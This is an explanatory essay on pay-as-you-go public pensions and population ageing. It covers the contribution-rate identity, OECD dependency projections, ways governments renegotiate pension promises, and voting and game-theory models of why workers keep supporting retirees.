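# Public pension promises and population ageing: why workers pay, when governments cut, and what happens to recipients with little power

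## What is a pay-as-you-go pension, and why does the number of workers per retiree matter?

A pay-as-you-go pension is a public pension that a government funds from current workers' contributions or taxes, without a matching fund of savings. Most public pensions in rich countries work this way. Workers give up a share of their wages, which the pension agency passes to retirees almost immediately, and in return they earn the right to a pension that later workers will pay for. Those later workers have not agreed to this, and some are not yet born. Economists therefore speak of an implicit intergenerational contract, the unwritten expectation that people who support today's retirees will get the same support in their turn. Population ageing makes this expectation more expensive for each worker to meet, because fewer workers pay for each pension. In the average member country of the OECD, a group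 of 38 mostly rich countries, programmes for old age and survivors cost 9.4% of GDP in 2023, about a fifth of all government spending, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*.

Social Security, the public pension of the United States, took in $1,449 billion in 2025 and cost $1,610 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). The missing $160 billion came out of reserves of government bonds, which stood at $2,561 billion at the end of the year, enough to cover only about a year and a half of payments. Even after counting those reserves, the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) puts the gap between income and scheduled benefits through 2100 at $29.3 trillion in present value.

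Nicholas Barr, an economist at the London School of Economics, points out in *Reforming pensions* (2002) that pensioners want food, heating and medical care, most of which other people must produce after the pensioners have stopped working. He sees two practical ways to get a claim on that future output. People can build up financial assets and sell them later, or they can obtain a promise from their children or the government. A pay-as-you-go retiree has a promise from the government. Her contributions went to people who were retired while she was working, and she now holds an entitlement under a statute, which a parliament can amend. In practice, governments often treat such entitlements as if they were contracts. The IMF (1996) compared them to the claims of government bondholders, but noted that their legal basis is often weaker.

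Savers face this problem too. If a large generation retires and a small one follows, Barr argues, the retirees all try to sell their assets to too few buyers, so asset prices fall, or they spend their bank balances on too few goods, so prices rise. Either way, they get less than they expected. Investing in younger countries helps, up to a point. Barr concludes that the choice between saving and pay-as-you-go matters much less than how much the economy produces, though advocates of funded pensions dispute this. But pay-as-you-go retirees lose money through legislation rather than through markets, which is why voting on the size of pensions matters so much.

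### The budget identity

Barr's arithmetic for a balanced scheme fits on one line. Let *s* be the contribution rate (the share of wages taken to pay for pensions), *W* the average wage, *L* the number of workers, *P* the average pension and *N* the number of pensioners. Money in equals money out:

*sWL = PN*

Dividing both sides by *WL* gives

*s = (P/W) ÷ (L/N)*

The first term on the right, *P/W*, is the benefit ratio, which is the average pension divided by the average wage. The second, *L/N*, is the support ratio, which is the number of workers per retiree. Its inverse is the dependency ratio. So the contribution rate equals the benefit ratio divided by the support ratio. This accounting identity holds in any year in which a scheme pays out exactly what it collects from workers. If general taxes pay for part of the pensions, it holds for the rest.

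The US Social Security Administration projects that Social Security will cost 15.37% of taxable wages in 2026, with about 2.6 workers per beneficiary. Multiplying the two gives an average benefit of about 40% of the average taxable wage. For 2085, the projected cost is 20.45% of taxable wages, with about 1.85 workers per beneficiary, which implies an average benefit of about 38%. Benefits barely change relative to wages over those sixty years, so the rise in cost comes from the fall in workers per beneficiary. The system's income stays at a little over 13% of taxable wages, which is less than its cost, and reserves are covering the difference for now.

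Suppose a simpler country where every worker earns 100, there are four workers per retiree, and the pension is 40. Each worker pays 10, a contribution rate of 10%, and keeps 90. If the support ratio then falls to two workers per retiree, the same rate raises only 20 for each pension, and somebody has to bear the shortfall of 20.

| | Contribution rate | Pension | Worker's net wage | Pension as share of net wage |
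|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four workers per retiree | 10% | 40 | 90 | 44% |
| Two workers, pension held | 20% | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Two workers, contribution held | 10% | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| Two workers, equal loss | 18.2% | 36.4 | 81.8 | 44% |

Keeping the pension fixed puts the whole cost on workers, whose net wage falls by 11%, while keeping the contribution rate fixed puts it all on retirees, who lose half their income. In the equal-loss row, all three people take the same proportional cut. Paying two workers 90 each and a retiree 40 would take 220, but the two wages total only 200, so each person loses 20/220, or about 9.1%. The net wage drops from 90 to 81.8 and the pension from 40 to 36.4. Most of the adjustment still comes from higher contributions because the workers had most of the income to begin with.

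This equal-loss rule comes from the economist Richard Musgrave, who proposed in 1981 that a fair scheme keeps the ratio of pensions to wages net of contributions constant. According to *Pension system design and intergenerational redistribution* (Vidlund, Väänänen and colleagues, 2017), Musgrave thought that schemes that put all the risk on either workers or pensioners are unfair, and therefore politically unsustainable once a population ages. A Belgian reform commission later based its proposal on the rule. *Towards an equitable and sustainable points system* (Schokkaert, Devolder and colleagues, 2017), which sets out that proposal, gives two reasons for the rule. It keeps the relative incomes of old and young the same, and it resembles the insurance people would want if they did not know which generation they would belong to.

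They also acknowledge the rule's limits. It fixes a ratio without determining what the ratio should be, so a country that starts with low pensions keeps them low. It ignores other taxes and transfers. The same 9% cut may also be much harder on a retiree near the poverty line than on a worker earning the average wage, which is why the Belgian plan also calls for a separate minimum income.

Economic growth can maintain the purchasing power of pensions even when there are fewer workers per retiree. Suppose that real wages double from 100 to 200 while the number of workers per retiree halves from four to two. Two workers each paying 10% of their wages still raise 40, so the retiree gets the full pension she expected. But that pension has fallen from 40% of the average wage to 20%. Barr considers it crucial that the retiree gets the real pension she was promised. Schokkaert and colleagues hold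 that a credible promise has to concern the retiree's income relative to that of workers. A government paying this pension would keep a promise about purchasing power but break one about relative income, so it matters which promise the law contains.

### What a later retirement age does

A higher retirement age raises the support ratio, which is fixed in all the options in the table. The country with two workers per retiree might have 200 workers and 100 retirees. If a higher retirement age keeps 20 of those 100 at work, 220 workers support 80 retirees, and the support ratio rises to 2.75. A pension of 40% of the wage then costs each worker about 14.5% of their wage instead of 20%. The effect is strong because each person who stays at work adds a contributor and removes a pensioner.

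Longer lives reduce the number of workers per retiree unless people also retire later. In a population with equal numbers at every age, where people work from 20 to 65 and die at 80, each person works for 45 years and is retired for 15, so there are three workers per retiree. If people live to 84 and still retire at 65, the ratio drops to about 2.4. If they retire at 68 instead, they work for 48 years and draw a pension for 16, which restores the ratio to three. Schokkaert and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, under which work and retirement keep constant shares of adult life. Young people would then be promised the same relative pension only if they work longer when they live longer. In practice, retirement ages have fallen well short of this. According to the column *Social Security & Budget Reforms Require A Measured Judgment*, Americans today would retire at about 78 if they had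 the same remaining life expectancy at retirement as retirees did in 1940.

Each generation should arguably bear the cost of its own longer life in this way, since it also gets the benefit. Responsibility for low birth rates is harder to assign. A higher pension age only helps if people can find and keep jobs. The OECD notes that an earlier increase in Austria raised employment by 9.8 percentage points among affected men and 11 points among affected women, but the response was strongest among healthy and well-paid workers. Others were more likely to look for another way to stop working.

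### How fast the ratio is changing

Across the OECD, there were 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000, and 33 in 2025. The OECD's *Recent pension reforms* projects 52 for 2050. This means the number of working-age people per older person fell from about 4.5 to 3, and is projected to fall to 1.9 by 2050. The drop from four to two in the worked example is therefore roughly the change under way in the average rich country.

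The average hides a very wide spread. Between 2025 and 2050 the figure rises by nearly 50 points in Korea and by 5 in Israel. Country figures from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* cover a slightly different period:

| People aged 65+ per 100 aged 20–64 | 2024 | 2054 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | 29.3 | 84.5 |
| Japan | 54.9 | 80.0 |
| Italy | 42.0 | 76.6 |
| OECD average | 32.6 | 55.2 |
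| United States | 30.8 | 42.9 |
| Mexico | 14.0 | 31.4 |
| Israel | 24.1 | 30.0 |

These figures are United Nations projections, which have overestimated births in the past. The 1994 edition projected an average OECD fertility rate of 2.01 children per woman for 2025, but the 2024 edition put it at 1.46. If the projections are still too high on births, there will be fewer workers per retiree in 2050 than they suggest. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, is more optimistic about some countries, and its 2050 figures for Italy and Spain are 10 points lower.

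These figures count people by age, but the budget identity depends on how many people contribute and how many draw pensions. Many people between 20 and 64 do not work. Across the OECD, only 65.5% of those aged 55 to 64 have a job. Many people also work past 65, including about a quarter of those aged 65 to 69, and 57% of that age group in Korea. Not all pensioners are over 65, either. Of the 70 million people who drew Social Security in December 2025, 8 million were disabled workers and their dependents and 6 million were survivors of workers who had died, according to 401(k) Specialist's *2026 Social Security Trustees Report Moves Insolvency to 2032* (2026). The United States has about 31 people over 65 per 100 of working age, but 38 beneficiaries per 100 workers who pay in.

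Pension spending depends on more than demography. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, splits changes in spending into the effects of the dependency ratio, the coverage ratio (how many people draw a pension relative to the number of old people), the benefit ratio and the labour market. In its breakdown of European projections, ageing raises spending in every country, while lower benefit ratios and later retirement offset part of the increase. Italy has one of the steepest projected rises in the old-age ratio, yet forecasters expect its pension spending to stay stable up to 2050, because reforms since the 1990s have cut replacement rates (a person's pension as a share of their earlier earnings) and tied the retirement age to life expectancy.

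### The layers of a promise, and what counts as renegotiation

A government can change the parts of a pension promise separately. For example, a woman of 50 has paid in for 25 years, and her father is retired. His monthly payment is a pension in payment. Her 25 years of contributions have given her rights already earned. The rights from her next 15 or so years of work are still to be earned, on whatever terms then apply. Indexation affects all three. It is the rule that raises a pension each year once it has started, usually in line with prices or wages.

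Pension rights that workers have not yet earned are the easiest to cut. Czechia is lowering its accrual rate, the share of earnings that each year of work adds to a pension, from 1.5% to 1.45%. Someone who works for 40 years under the new rate will get a pension of 58% of reference earnings instead of 60%. Other changes can reduce the value of years already worked. Slovenia, for example, used to calculate pensions from a worker's best 24 consecutive years and is moving to 40 years minus the worst five. Raising the retirement age has a similar effect, because a pension that starts at 65 is worth more than the same pension starting at 67. Legislators often soften such changes by exempting people who have already retired or are close to it, which is known as grandfathering.

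Changing how pensions are indexed is a less visible way to reduce them. Suppose a pension starts at 40% of the average wage and then rises with prices, while wages grow 1.5% a year faster. After 20 years the retiree can buy exactly what she could at the start, but her pension has fallen to about 30% of the average wage. Slovenia is shifting its indexation formula towards prices. Austria now raises pensions of up to €2,500 by a percentage and larger pensions by a fixed sum.

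From here on, "renegotiation" means a lawful change to what was promised, at any of these layers. Examples include a new accrual rate, a later pension age, weaker indexation and a cut in monthly payments. Increases count too, such as Switzerland's recent addition of a thirteenth monthly payment. The change may come from a vote or an automatic rule. Raising contributions while leaving pensions alone does not count, because that is the cost of keeping the promise. Korea's plan to raise contributions from 9% to 13% of wages by 2033 is therefore not a renegotiation by itself. Inflation eroding a pension that the law never indexed does not count either, but suspending indexation that the law provided does.

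A government defaults when it fails to pay pensions that the law still requires, which is different from changing the law to reduce them. The distinction is usually clear, but it may soon become less so in the United States. The Social Security Administration expects the retirement fund's reserves to run out in late 2032. The fund's income would then cover 78% of scheduled benefits, and it has no general power to borrow the rest. If Congress does nothing, the benefit formula will still yield the full amount, but the financing rules will allow only part of it to be paid on time. Retirees will lose about a fifth of their pensions even though nobody voted to cut them.

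## Why would a majority of voters choose to pay pensions at all?

A parliament can change every layer of a pension promise, so a public pension survives only while enough voters want to keep it. Retirees are too few to form a majority. People aged 65 and over cast about a fifth of the votes in the 2000 US presidential election (Bohn, 2003, *Will Social Security and Medicare Remain Viable*). Younger people cast the rest, and the workers among them pay for the pensions. If voters considered only whether they gained or lost money from the system this year, a majority would abolish it. Yet in 1993 only Bangladesh, Myanmar, Thailand and five African countries had no compulsory old-age scheme (Breyer and Craig, 1995, *Voting on Social Security*).

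Many workers must therefore be willing to tax themselves to support people who have stopped working. Kindness to the old is probably part of the reason. But Bohn notes that Social Security pays larger pensions to people who earned more, which would be odd if the aim were charity. Most economists have instead tried to identify workers who benefit from the system themselves.

### The median-voter method

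The usual tool for answering this question is the median-voter method, which predicts the result of a majority vote from the preferences of one person. Suppose people vote only on the contribution rate, and the budget identity then determines the pension. A third of voters are young and want a rate of 0%, a third are middle-aged and want 15%, and a third are old and want 30%. A proposal of 15% beats 20%, because the young and the middle-aged both prefer the lower rate. It also beats 10%, because the middle-aged and the old both prefer the higher one. No other rate can defeat it. The same reasoning applies to any number of voters. If they line up by their favourite rate, the middle voter's favourite wins, because everybody on one side of her joins her against any proposal from the other side.

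The method assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are above or below it. A voter who wanted either a generous pension or none at all, and disliked a small one most, would not fit this assumption.

It also assumes that people vote on one issue. Suppose the same three groups had to divide 90 among themselves. An equal split of 30 each loses to a proposal that gives the young and the middle-aged 45 each. That loses to one that gives the young 60 and the old 30, which loses to one that gives the middle-aged and the old 45 each. Every possible split loses to some other split. In their survey of this literature, *The political economy of social security*, Galasso and Profeta (2002) note that votes on several issues at once typically have no stable outcome. Economists can get one by, for example, having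 voters settle each issue separately or modelling the bargaining between parties, but the predicted policy depends on which method they choose.

Elections are about many things besides pensions, and legislators bundle measures together. Breyer and Craig give the example of a 1994 US bill that restricted benefits for alcoholics and drug addicts and also made the Social Security Administration an independent agency. It passed by 413 votes to 0, so researchers cannot infer from the vote who gains from Social Security.

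The early models also assumed that the vote binds everyone permanently. This assumption matters a great deal for the best-known explanation of why workers support pensions.

### Past contributions are a sunk cost

The economist Edgar Browning proposed in 1975 that a majority supports pensions because past contributions are a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover. A worker of 50 has contributed for decades, and abolishing pensions would not give her that money back. When she votes, she should therefore compare only the contributions she still has to make with the pension she will get. The older she is, the better the deal looks, because she has fewer contributions left to make for the same pension.

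Suppose a country has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people. Each stage of life lasts one 20-year period, and wages do not grow. Every young or middle-aged worker pays 1 per period towards pensions. There are two workers per retiree, so each retiree receives 2. People can also invest in capital, which earns 2% a year.

| Voter | Still to pay | Still to receive | Yearly return | Same payments invested at 2% |
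|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 now, 1 in 20 years | 2 in 40 years | 0% | 3.69 |
| Middle-aged | 1 now | 2 in 20 years | 3.5% | 1.49 |
| Old | Nothing | 2 now | No cost | 0 |

The young pay twice and receive twice the amount of a single payment, so they only get their money back and would earn much more by investing in capital. The middle-aged receive the same amount but pay only once, which gives them a return of about 3.5% a year, well above the return on capital. The old pay nothing. The middle-aged and the old together make up two-thirds of the voters, so a majority votes for the pension.

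Every young voter who loses this election will be middle-aged 20 years later, and will then have reason to vote for the pension. Over her whole life, she still earns 0% on her contributions when she could have earned 2%. Only people who were already middle-aged or old when the system began gain overall. Boldrin and Rustichini (1995), in *Equilibria with Social Security*, find such a windfall for the first retirees in every version of their voting model in which workers choose to start a pension. Browning concluded that democracies would adopt larger pensions than is efficient, because the median voter does not count the full cost.

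Galasso and Profeta give the general formula. If each generation is larger than the one before by a fraction *n*, every retiree has 1 + *n* middle-aged workers and (1 + *n*)² young ones to support her. A payment of 1 in middle age then brings back

*(1 + n)(2 + n)*

which is 2 when *n* is zero. If the population grows by 1% a year, *n* is about 0.22 over 20 years, and the middle-aged voter gets back 2.71, or 5.1% a year. The young earn only the 1% at which the population grows. Growth in wages raises both returns in a similar way. If population and wages together grew faster than capital earned, the pension would be a good investment even for the young, and there would be no puzzle to solve. Galasso and Profeta report that economists have largely dropped this explanation, since the evidence, though disputed, suggests that capital usually earns more.

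The middle-aged voter's decision depends heavily on what her money could earn elsewhere. If capital earned 4%, her payment of 1 would grow to 2.19 in 20 years, more than the pension. She would then vote with the young against the pension, and it would lose by two to one.

Breyer and Craig describe two reasons why the middle-aged voter in the example would not want the highest possible contribution rate, even though she gains on every unit she pays in. First, she cannot borrow against her future pension, so a very high rate would leave her with too little to live on now. Second, high rates may discourage people from working, which would reduce the wages that pay for pensions.

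The weak point in Browning's argument is voters' belief that the system will last. Breyer and Craig call this belief irrational, because the median voter changes as the population does, and a new median voter would want a different contribution rate. If later workers abolish the pension, today's middle-aged voter pays 1 and gets nothing. With capital earning 2%, she needs at least a 74% chance of receiving the full pension for paying to be worthwhile, even if she does not mind the risk. Browning's defenders replied that countries rarely vote on pensions, but this does not explain why later workers would keep the system when they do vote. That question is the subject of the next section.

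### Redistribution from rich to poor

*A Positive Theory of Social Security* (Tabellini, 1990) drops the assumption of a binding vote. In its model, people vote on pensions in every period, and the result has no effect on later votes, so workers cannot expect anything in return for what they pay. Some support pensions anyway because pensions also redistribute from rich to poor and because children care a little about their parents.

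In his model each worker pays the same share of her wage, and every retiree gets the same pension. Suppose there are three retirees, each with two working children, and the contribution rate is 10%. The children in one family earn 50 each, in another 80 each, and in the last 170 each. Total contributions are 60, so every retiree gets 20. Suppose also that the children count 1 given to their parent as worth 0.6 to themselves. They would never hand over money privately, since it would cost them 1 to gain 0.6. The vote is different:

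| Family | Children pay together | Parent receives | Worth to the children | Children's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wages | 10 | 20 | 12 | For |
| Middle wages | 16 | 20 | 12 | Against |
| High wages | 34 | 20 | 12 | Against |

The two low-paid children vote for the pension because richer families pay part of what their parent receives. They and the three retirees make up five of the nine voters, as long as the parent of the best-paid children does not care too much about their loss to vote for it. No one here is making an investment, so it does not matter what later voters do.

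Tabellini's model implies that countries with more unequal incomes should have larger pension systems, since more workers would then gain from a flat pension. He compared countries using figures from around 1980 and found this pattern, most clearly when he measured pensions and welfare as a share of government spending. The pattern did not hold among the industrialised countries alone, though he had few of them. According to Galasso and Profeta, Breyer and Craig later studied rich OECD democracies from 1960 to 1990 and found no effect of overall inequality, but a weak effect when they counted inequality only in countries with flat pensions.

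Redistribution also seems unlikely to be the main attraction, because more redistributive pension systems tend to be smaller. *Why Are More Redistributive Social Security Systems Smaller* (Koethenbuerger, Poutvaara and Profeta, 2005) cites effective contribution rates in 1995 that averaged 19% in countries with mostly flat pensions and 35% in countries that tie pensions to past earnings. The paper attributes the difference to the effect on work. If a worker's contributions raise her own pension, she treats them less like a tax and works more, so a high contribution rate does less damage and older workers at many wage levels will vote for it. The paper's simulations of eight European countries reproduce the pattern, and in them the coalition for pensions does not depend much on the low-paid.

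Tabellini acknowledges that the low-paid workers in his model support pensions only because no other policy on offer takes money from the rich. If the government could also pay a cash benefit to every young person, all the workers would vote against pensions, and the poor among them would get their redistribution from the cash benefit instead. He suggests that history may explain why poor workers formed a coalition with retirees, but leaves the question open. Galasso and Profeta describe a later model by Juan Ignacio Conde-Ruiz and Galasso in which voters approve both programmes, provided that they decide on each one separately, incomes are unequal enough and there are enough old people. In that model, retirees and low-paid workers pass the pension, and low-paid workers alone pass the cash benefit.

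### Wages and the return on savings

Pensions may also benefit people who already have savings. Workers who expect a pension save less, so the economy builds up less capital. When capital is scarce, wages fall and each unit of capital earns more. A middle-aged voter with savings gains from the higher return, while the lower wages affect only their remaining working years.

Suppose she has saved 100 and will retire in 20 years. Her savings will grow to 149 at 2% a year, or 164 at 2.5%. If the pension system raises the return from 2% to 2.5%, she gains 15 on her savings, before counting the pension itself. She could then rationally vote for a pension that was a slightly worse investment than capital.

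A vote for public pensions can raise the return on capital because it makes everybody save less at once, whereas one person saving less would not change the return. In *Political Equilibria with Social Security*, Boldrin and Rustichini (2000) argue that the median voter restricts the supply of savings much as a monopolist restricts output, and that the higher return can make up for the tax.

Cooley and Soares (1999), in *Privatizing Social Security*, combine this effect with Browning's argument. In their model, people live for up to four periods of 15 years and work for the first three. They had found earlier that rational voters would introduce a pay-as-you-go pension even though welfare would be higher without one. Once introduced, the system is hard to remove. Every politically feasible way they found to phase it out relied heavily on government debt, which moves part of the cost to people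 not yet born, who cannot vote.

This explanation depends on how much pensions reduce saving and how much the return on capital responds. Galasso and Profeta wrote in 2002 that nobody had tested whether the effect matters in practice. They also note that pension contributions may discourage work. If labour becomes scarcer, wages rise and the return on capital falls, which works against the effect. In a small country that trades freely with the rest of the world, investors can move money across the border, so the pension system will hardly change the return. Such countries also have large public pensions, so the effect seems unlikely to be the general reason pensions exist, though it probably helps explain support for them in a large economy such as the United States.

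### Retirees as a pressure group

The explanations so far all require a majority who gain from pensions. But a minority can also get its way if it cares more and organises better, and retirees seem well placed to do so. A steelworker may care about import tariffs and a nurse about hospital budgets, as well as taxes and schools. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, argue that workers have to divide their political effort between their occupation and their age group, while retirees can put all of theirs into getting more for the old.

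In an earlier version of the theory, as Galasso and Profeta explain it, each age group lobbies the government for money from the other, and lobbying takes time away from work. Older people tend to earn less, on this account, so they lose less income by retiring, and retirement gives them plenty of time for politics. The young resist only weakly because they expect to be old one day.

The theory can explain why many public pensions push people to stop working, a feature the voting models mostly ignore. If pensions didn't do this, the old would have less time to defend them. In *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999) report that systems with such incentives are larger, and that political surveys across countries show the old to be more single-minded. The theory also applies to dictatorships, many of which run public pensions even though they don't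 depend on votes.

Tabellini objects that lobbies usually win when the cost to each taxpayer is too small to notice. A sugar tariff may cost a household a few dollars a year, which is not worth a protest. Pension contributions are far larger. Tabellini cites a finding from the 1980s that more than half of American workers paid more in social insurance contributions than in income tax. They seem unlikely to have put up with this for decades if they had nothing to gain. Pressure from retirees may well make pensions larger, but when contributions are this high, retirees probably need support from many workers as well.

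### Do American voters gain?

Galasso (2002), in *Social Security: A Financial Appraisal for the Median Voter*, checked Browning's argument against actual contributions and benefits for US presidential elections from 1964 to 1996. The median age of people who said they had voted was between 43 and 46. Galasso assumed a married couple of that age with the median family income, in which the husband earned 70% of the couple's wages. He then calculated the rate of return on their remaining contributions, including the employer's share, and ignored what they had paid before the election.

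This differs from the usual way of measuring returns. For example, *Internal Real Rates of Return Under the OASDI Program for Hypothetical Workers* (Rose and Burkhalter, 2025), by the Social Security Administration's actuaries, compares all of a worker's expected contributions with all of her expected benefits. That figure is relevant to a young worker, but Galasso's is the relevant one for a voter of 45.

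For the first four elections, he could compare Social Security with what the couple would have earned by investing the same money until retirement:

| Election | Median age of voters | Social Security | Shares (S&P index) | Government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 46 | 9.8% | 0.7% | −3.8% |
| 1968 | 46 | 8.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 1972 | 44 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 1976 | 45 | 6.3% | 9.4% | 5.0% |

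The return on Social Security fell over these years, partly because contribution rates rose and partly because the median voter was younger after 18-year-olds gained the vote. The returns for later elections, which rely on estimates of future contributions and benefits, ranged from 5.7% in 1984 to 7.0% in 1996. Between 1964 and 1996, shares earned an average of 5.6% and government bonds 2.1%.

These figures support Browning, with some qualifications. The median voter of 1976 would have done better in shares, but she could not have known that, and shares carry much more risk than a public pension. Galasso's estimates for the later elections assume that contribution rates stay at their 1996 level and that Congress does not cut benefits much. If either assumption fails, the returns are lower. Returns also vary between households. In 1976 a couple with one earner could expect 7.4%, while a single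 man on the same income could expect 3.6%, so people of the same age had very different financial incentives to support the system.

Galasso argues that the median voter did not vote for more Social Security, even if it was a good investment, because each electorate can raise contributions and pensions only for the present. It cannot make later voters pay for a larger pension when its own members retire.

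The economist Henning Bohn estimated the age at which the benefits an American can still expect become worth more than the contributions she still has to pay. Using official projections from 2003 and a real interest rate of 3%, he put this break-even age at 38 for retirement pensions and 25 for the hospital insurance in Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans. The median voter was between 43 and 47, depending on whether one counts everyone of voting age or only people who vote, so a comfortable majority stood to gain financially from keeping both programmes.

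Bohn made several assumptions that count against Social Security. He ignored the pensions it pays to widows and widowers, and he assumed that contributions would rise enough to pay promised benefits. When he instead froze contributions and cut benefits to match, the break-even age for pensions rose to 42, which still leaves a majority in favour.

Medicare's low figure is partly due to its rising cost. A voter who expects health spending to grow pays for today's treatment and later receives more expensive treatment funded by younger workers. Bohn's high-cost projections therefore produce more support for both programmes in 2003 than his low-cost ones. This result calls for caution, because an expanding programme is attractive to its current members only if later workers agree to pay the larger bills, and Bohn considers Medicare the more likely of the two to get into trouble.

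The interest rate matters even more. In Bohn's projections for 2030, the break-even age for pensions is 42 at an interest rate of 3%, 49 at 5% and 51 at 6%. He expected the median age to be 48 among all adults and 52 among those who vote, so a majority for pensions becomes doubtful at the higher rates. Bohn suspects this is why replacing Social Security with private accounts was popular during the 1990s stock market boom, when many people expected high returns.

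On the other hand, abolishing Social Security would save workers less than its full cost, because many retirees would become poor and voters would probably not let them starve. If taxpayers had to spend 40% of the money on the old anyway, the break-even age for pensions in 2030 would drop from 42 to 29. A little altruism can thus give workers a selfish reason to keep the system, even if that altruism would never lead them to create one.

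When Bohn presented the first version of this analysis in 1998, most of his audience thought that a major reform of Social Security was imminent. Five years later there had been none, and Congress was debating whether to add prescription drugs to Medicare. This fits his prediction, although many other things can stop a reform in Congress. His calculations and Galasso's show that a majority had a financial reason to support the system if it expected to be paid, but not that people actually vote by comparing returns. Many Americans under 30 did not expect to be paid, which Bohn thought harmless as long as they changed their minds by their forties. But if enough voters over 45 came to believe that Social Security would be gone before they retired, they would have good reason to vote against it, and doing so would bring about the outcome they expected.

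## What makes the next generation of workers keep the arrangement?

Expectations can sustain a pension system as well as destroy it. When workers believe that the next generation will support them only if they support today's retirees, they have a selfish reason to pay, even though any later vote can undo this one. The economist Peter Hammond set out this idea in 1975, and a 1985 paper by Sjoblom applied it to repeated elections. In this account, the implicit contract between generations consists of how each generation expects the next to respond to its vote.

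In a 1982 paper, Hu had already changed Browning's model so that voters could vote again. But according to Galasso and Profeta, those voters only guessed at the probability that today's result would affect later ones. In Sjoblom's model, voters have a reason to expect that effect.

### Why workers pay, and why they would punish

In Hammond's pension game, people live for two periods. They work in the first, when they decide whether to pay a pension to the generation before them, and they are retired in the second. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, used these payoffs in a laboratory version of the game:

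| | Next generation pays | Next generation refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This generation pays | 50 | 15 |
| This generation refuses | 70 | 30 |

Workers are better off refusing to pay whatever the next generation does, by 20 if it pays and by 15 if it refuses. So if the next generation's decision does not depend on this one's, workers refuse, and every generation gets 30 when it could have had 50. Elections have the same problem because workers outnumber retirees. If today's vote has no effect on later votes, selfish workers will set any transfer that goes only to the old to zero.

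Suppose each generation pays if all earlier generations paid, and otherwise refuses. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy, because one refusal leads every later generation to refuse. Boldrin and Rustichini prove that no generation can gain by departing from it, as long as a lasting pension is at least as good for workers as no pension.

If every earlier generation has paid, a generation that pays will get 50. If it refuses, it will get only 30, because the next generation will refuse too. It therefore pays. If any earlier generation has refused, the next generation will refuse whatever the current one does. The current generation would then get 15 by paying and 30 by refusing, so it refuses.

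Workers therefore sacrifice nothing by carrying out the punishment. They keep their money because they no longer expect to get back what they pay in, so they don't need to be angry with the retirees who broke the contract or care about deterring anyone. Cooley and Soares describe this as a loss of confidence: if workers vote against paying today, people in the next period stop believing the system will last, and it collapses. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if every step, including the punishment, is in the interest of whoever has to take it.

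This punishment is very harsh on people who did nothing wrong, because after a single refusal all later generations get 30 instead of 50. But workers would not follow a milder rule based only on the previous generation's choice, paying it if it paid and refusing if it refused. Suppose the previous generation refused. If today's workers follow the rule and refuse too, their successors will refuse them and they will get 30. If they pay instead, their successors will pay them and they will get 50. They will therefore pay, and a generation that expects this can refuse without fear of punishment.

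A more complicated rule avoids the problem. Workers refuse to support retirees who wrongly refused to pay, but support those who refused only as punishment. A generation that punishes then gets 70, because it pays nothing and still receives a pension. The system restarts one generation later. The rule requires voters to know why earlier generations refused and to agree on which refusals were justified.

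Workers would refuse to pay if they knew the next generation would refuse. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, that generation would therefore refuse, and so would every generation before it. But the arrangement can last if nobody knows when it will end. In a version of Boldrin and Rustichini's model with random population growth, workers keep paying even though everyone knows that the system will eventually be abandoned and that some generation will pay without being repaid.

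### How confident workers have to be

A simplified condition shows how much confidence the arrangement needs. Suppose *N* workers share the cost of one pension, so each pays 1/*N* of it. Let *q* be the amount by which paying today raises a worker's chance of getting her own pension, and let *d* be the value today of 1 received when she is retired. If she makes one payment and later receives one pension of the same size, paying is worthwhile when

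*dq > 1/N*

With four workers per retiree, a worker gains from paying only if the discounted chance that her payment secures her own pension exceeds 25%. With two workers per retiree, that chance must exceed 50%. Population ageing therefore makes the arrangement more fragile even if workers trust later voters as much as before.

The relevant chance, *q*, is how much more likely a worker is to receive a pension if her generation pays than if it does not. If those chances are 90% and 60%, *q* is only 30%, and her confidence that she will get a pension even if her generation does not pay weakens her reason to pay. Under the grim trigger strategy *q* is 100%, because she is certain to get a pension if her generation pays and certain to get nothing if it refuses.

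Real workers pay for decades rather than once, so the condition fits some better than others. It fits a worker of 50 who will retire at 65 and die at 80, because she has as many years of payments ahead of her as years of pension. Each payment comes back to her 15 years later, so at an interest rate of 2% she needs a *q* of about 34% with four workers per retiree, 45% with three and 67% with two. The condition does not fit a worker of 20, who has all her payments ahead of her. Like the young voter in the earlier example, she would only get her money back even if her pension were certain.

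The condition also assumes that one worker decides for her whole generation. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a purely selfish person would have little reason to think about the consequences of her vote, or to vote at all. Boldrin and Rustichini deal with this by treating each generation as one player, while Cooley and Soares assume that people vote for the outcome they prefer.

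The threat of losing a pension only works if the pension is worth having. Boldrin and Rustichini show how the threat can fail. Suppose that people work for one period, and that the return on capital exceeds the combined growth of population and wages by about 2% a year. Over a generation of 35 years, money invested in capital doubles relative to money paid into pensions. Workers who pay 5% of their wages will then be as well off as without the system only if the next generation pays at least 10%. That generation will need its successors to pay 20%, and the rate must keep doubling until it reaches an impossible 160%, so no strategy of rewards and punishments can sustain the pension.

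An explanation based on repeated voting still depends on the earlier explanations of why workers gain from pensions. It needs something like Browning's sunk-cost argument, but without his assumption that one vote binds everyone who comes later.

### Could a generation cancel the old pension and start a new one?

The best result in the table is 70, for a generation that does not pay but receives a pension. Workers might try to get this result by abolishing the existing pension and legislating a new one, with themselves as its first recipients. The original system also began by paying people who had not contributed.

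The grim trigger strategy prevents this, because later workers treat the abolition as a refusal and do not pay into the replacement. If abolition worked once, they could also cancel the new pension and start a third, and so could their successors. A worker who pays into a pension that any generation can cancel and restart is unlikely to get her money back.

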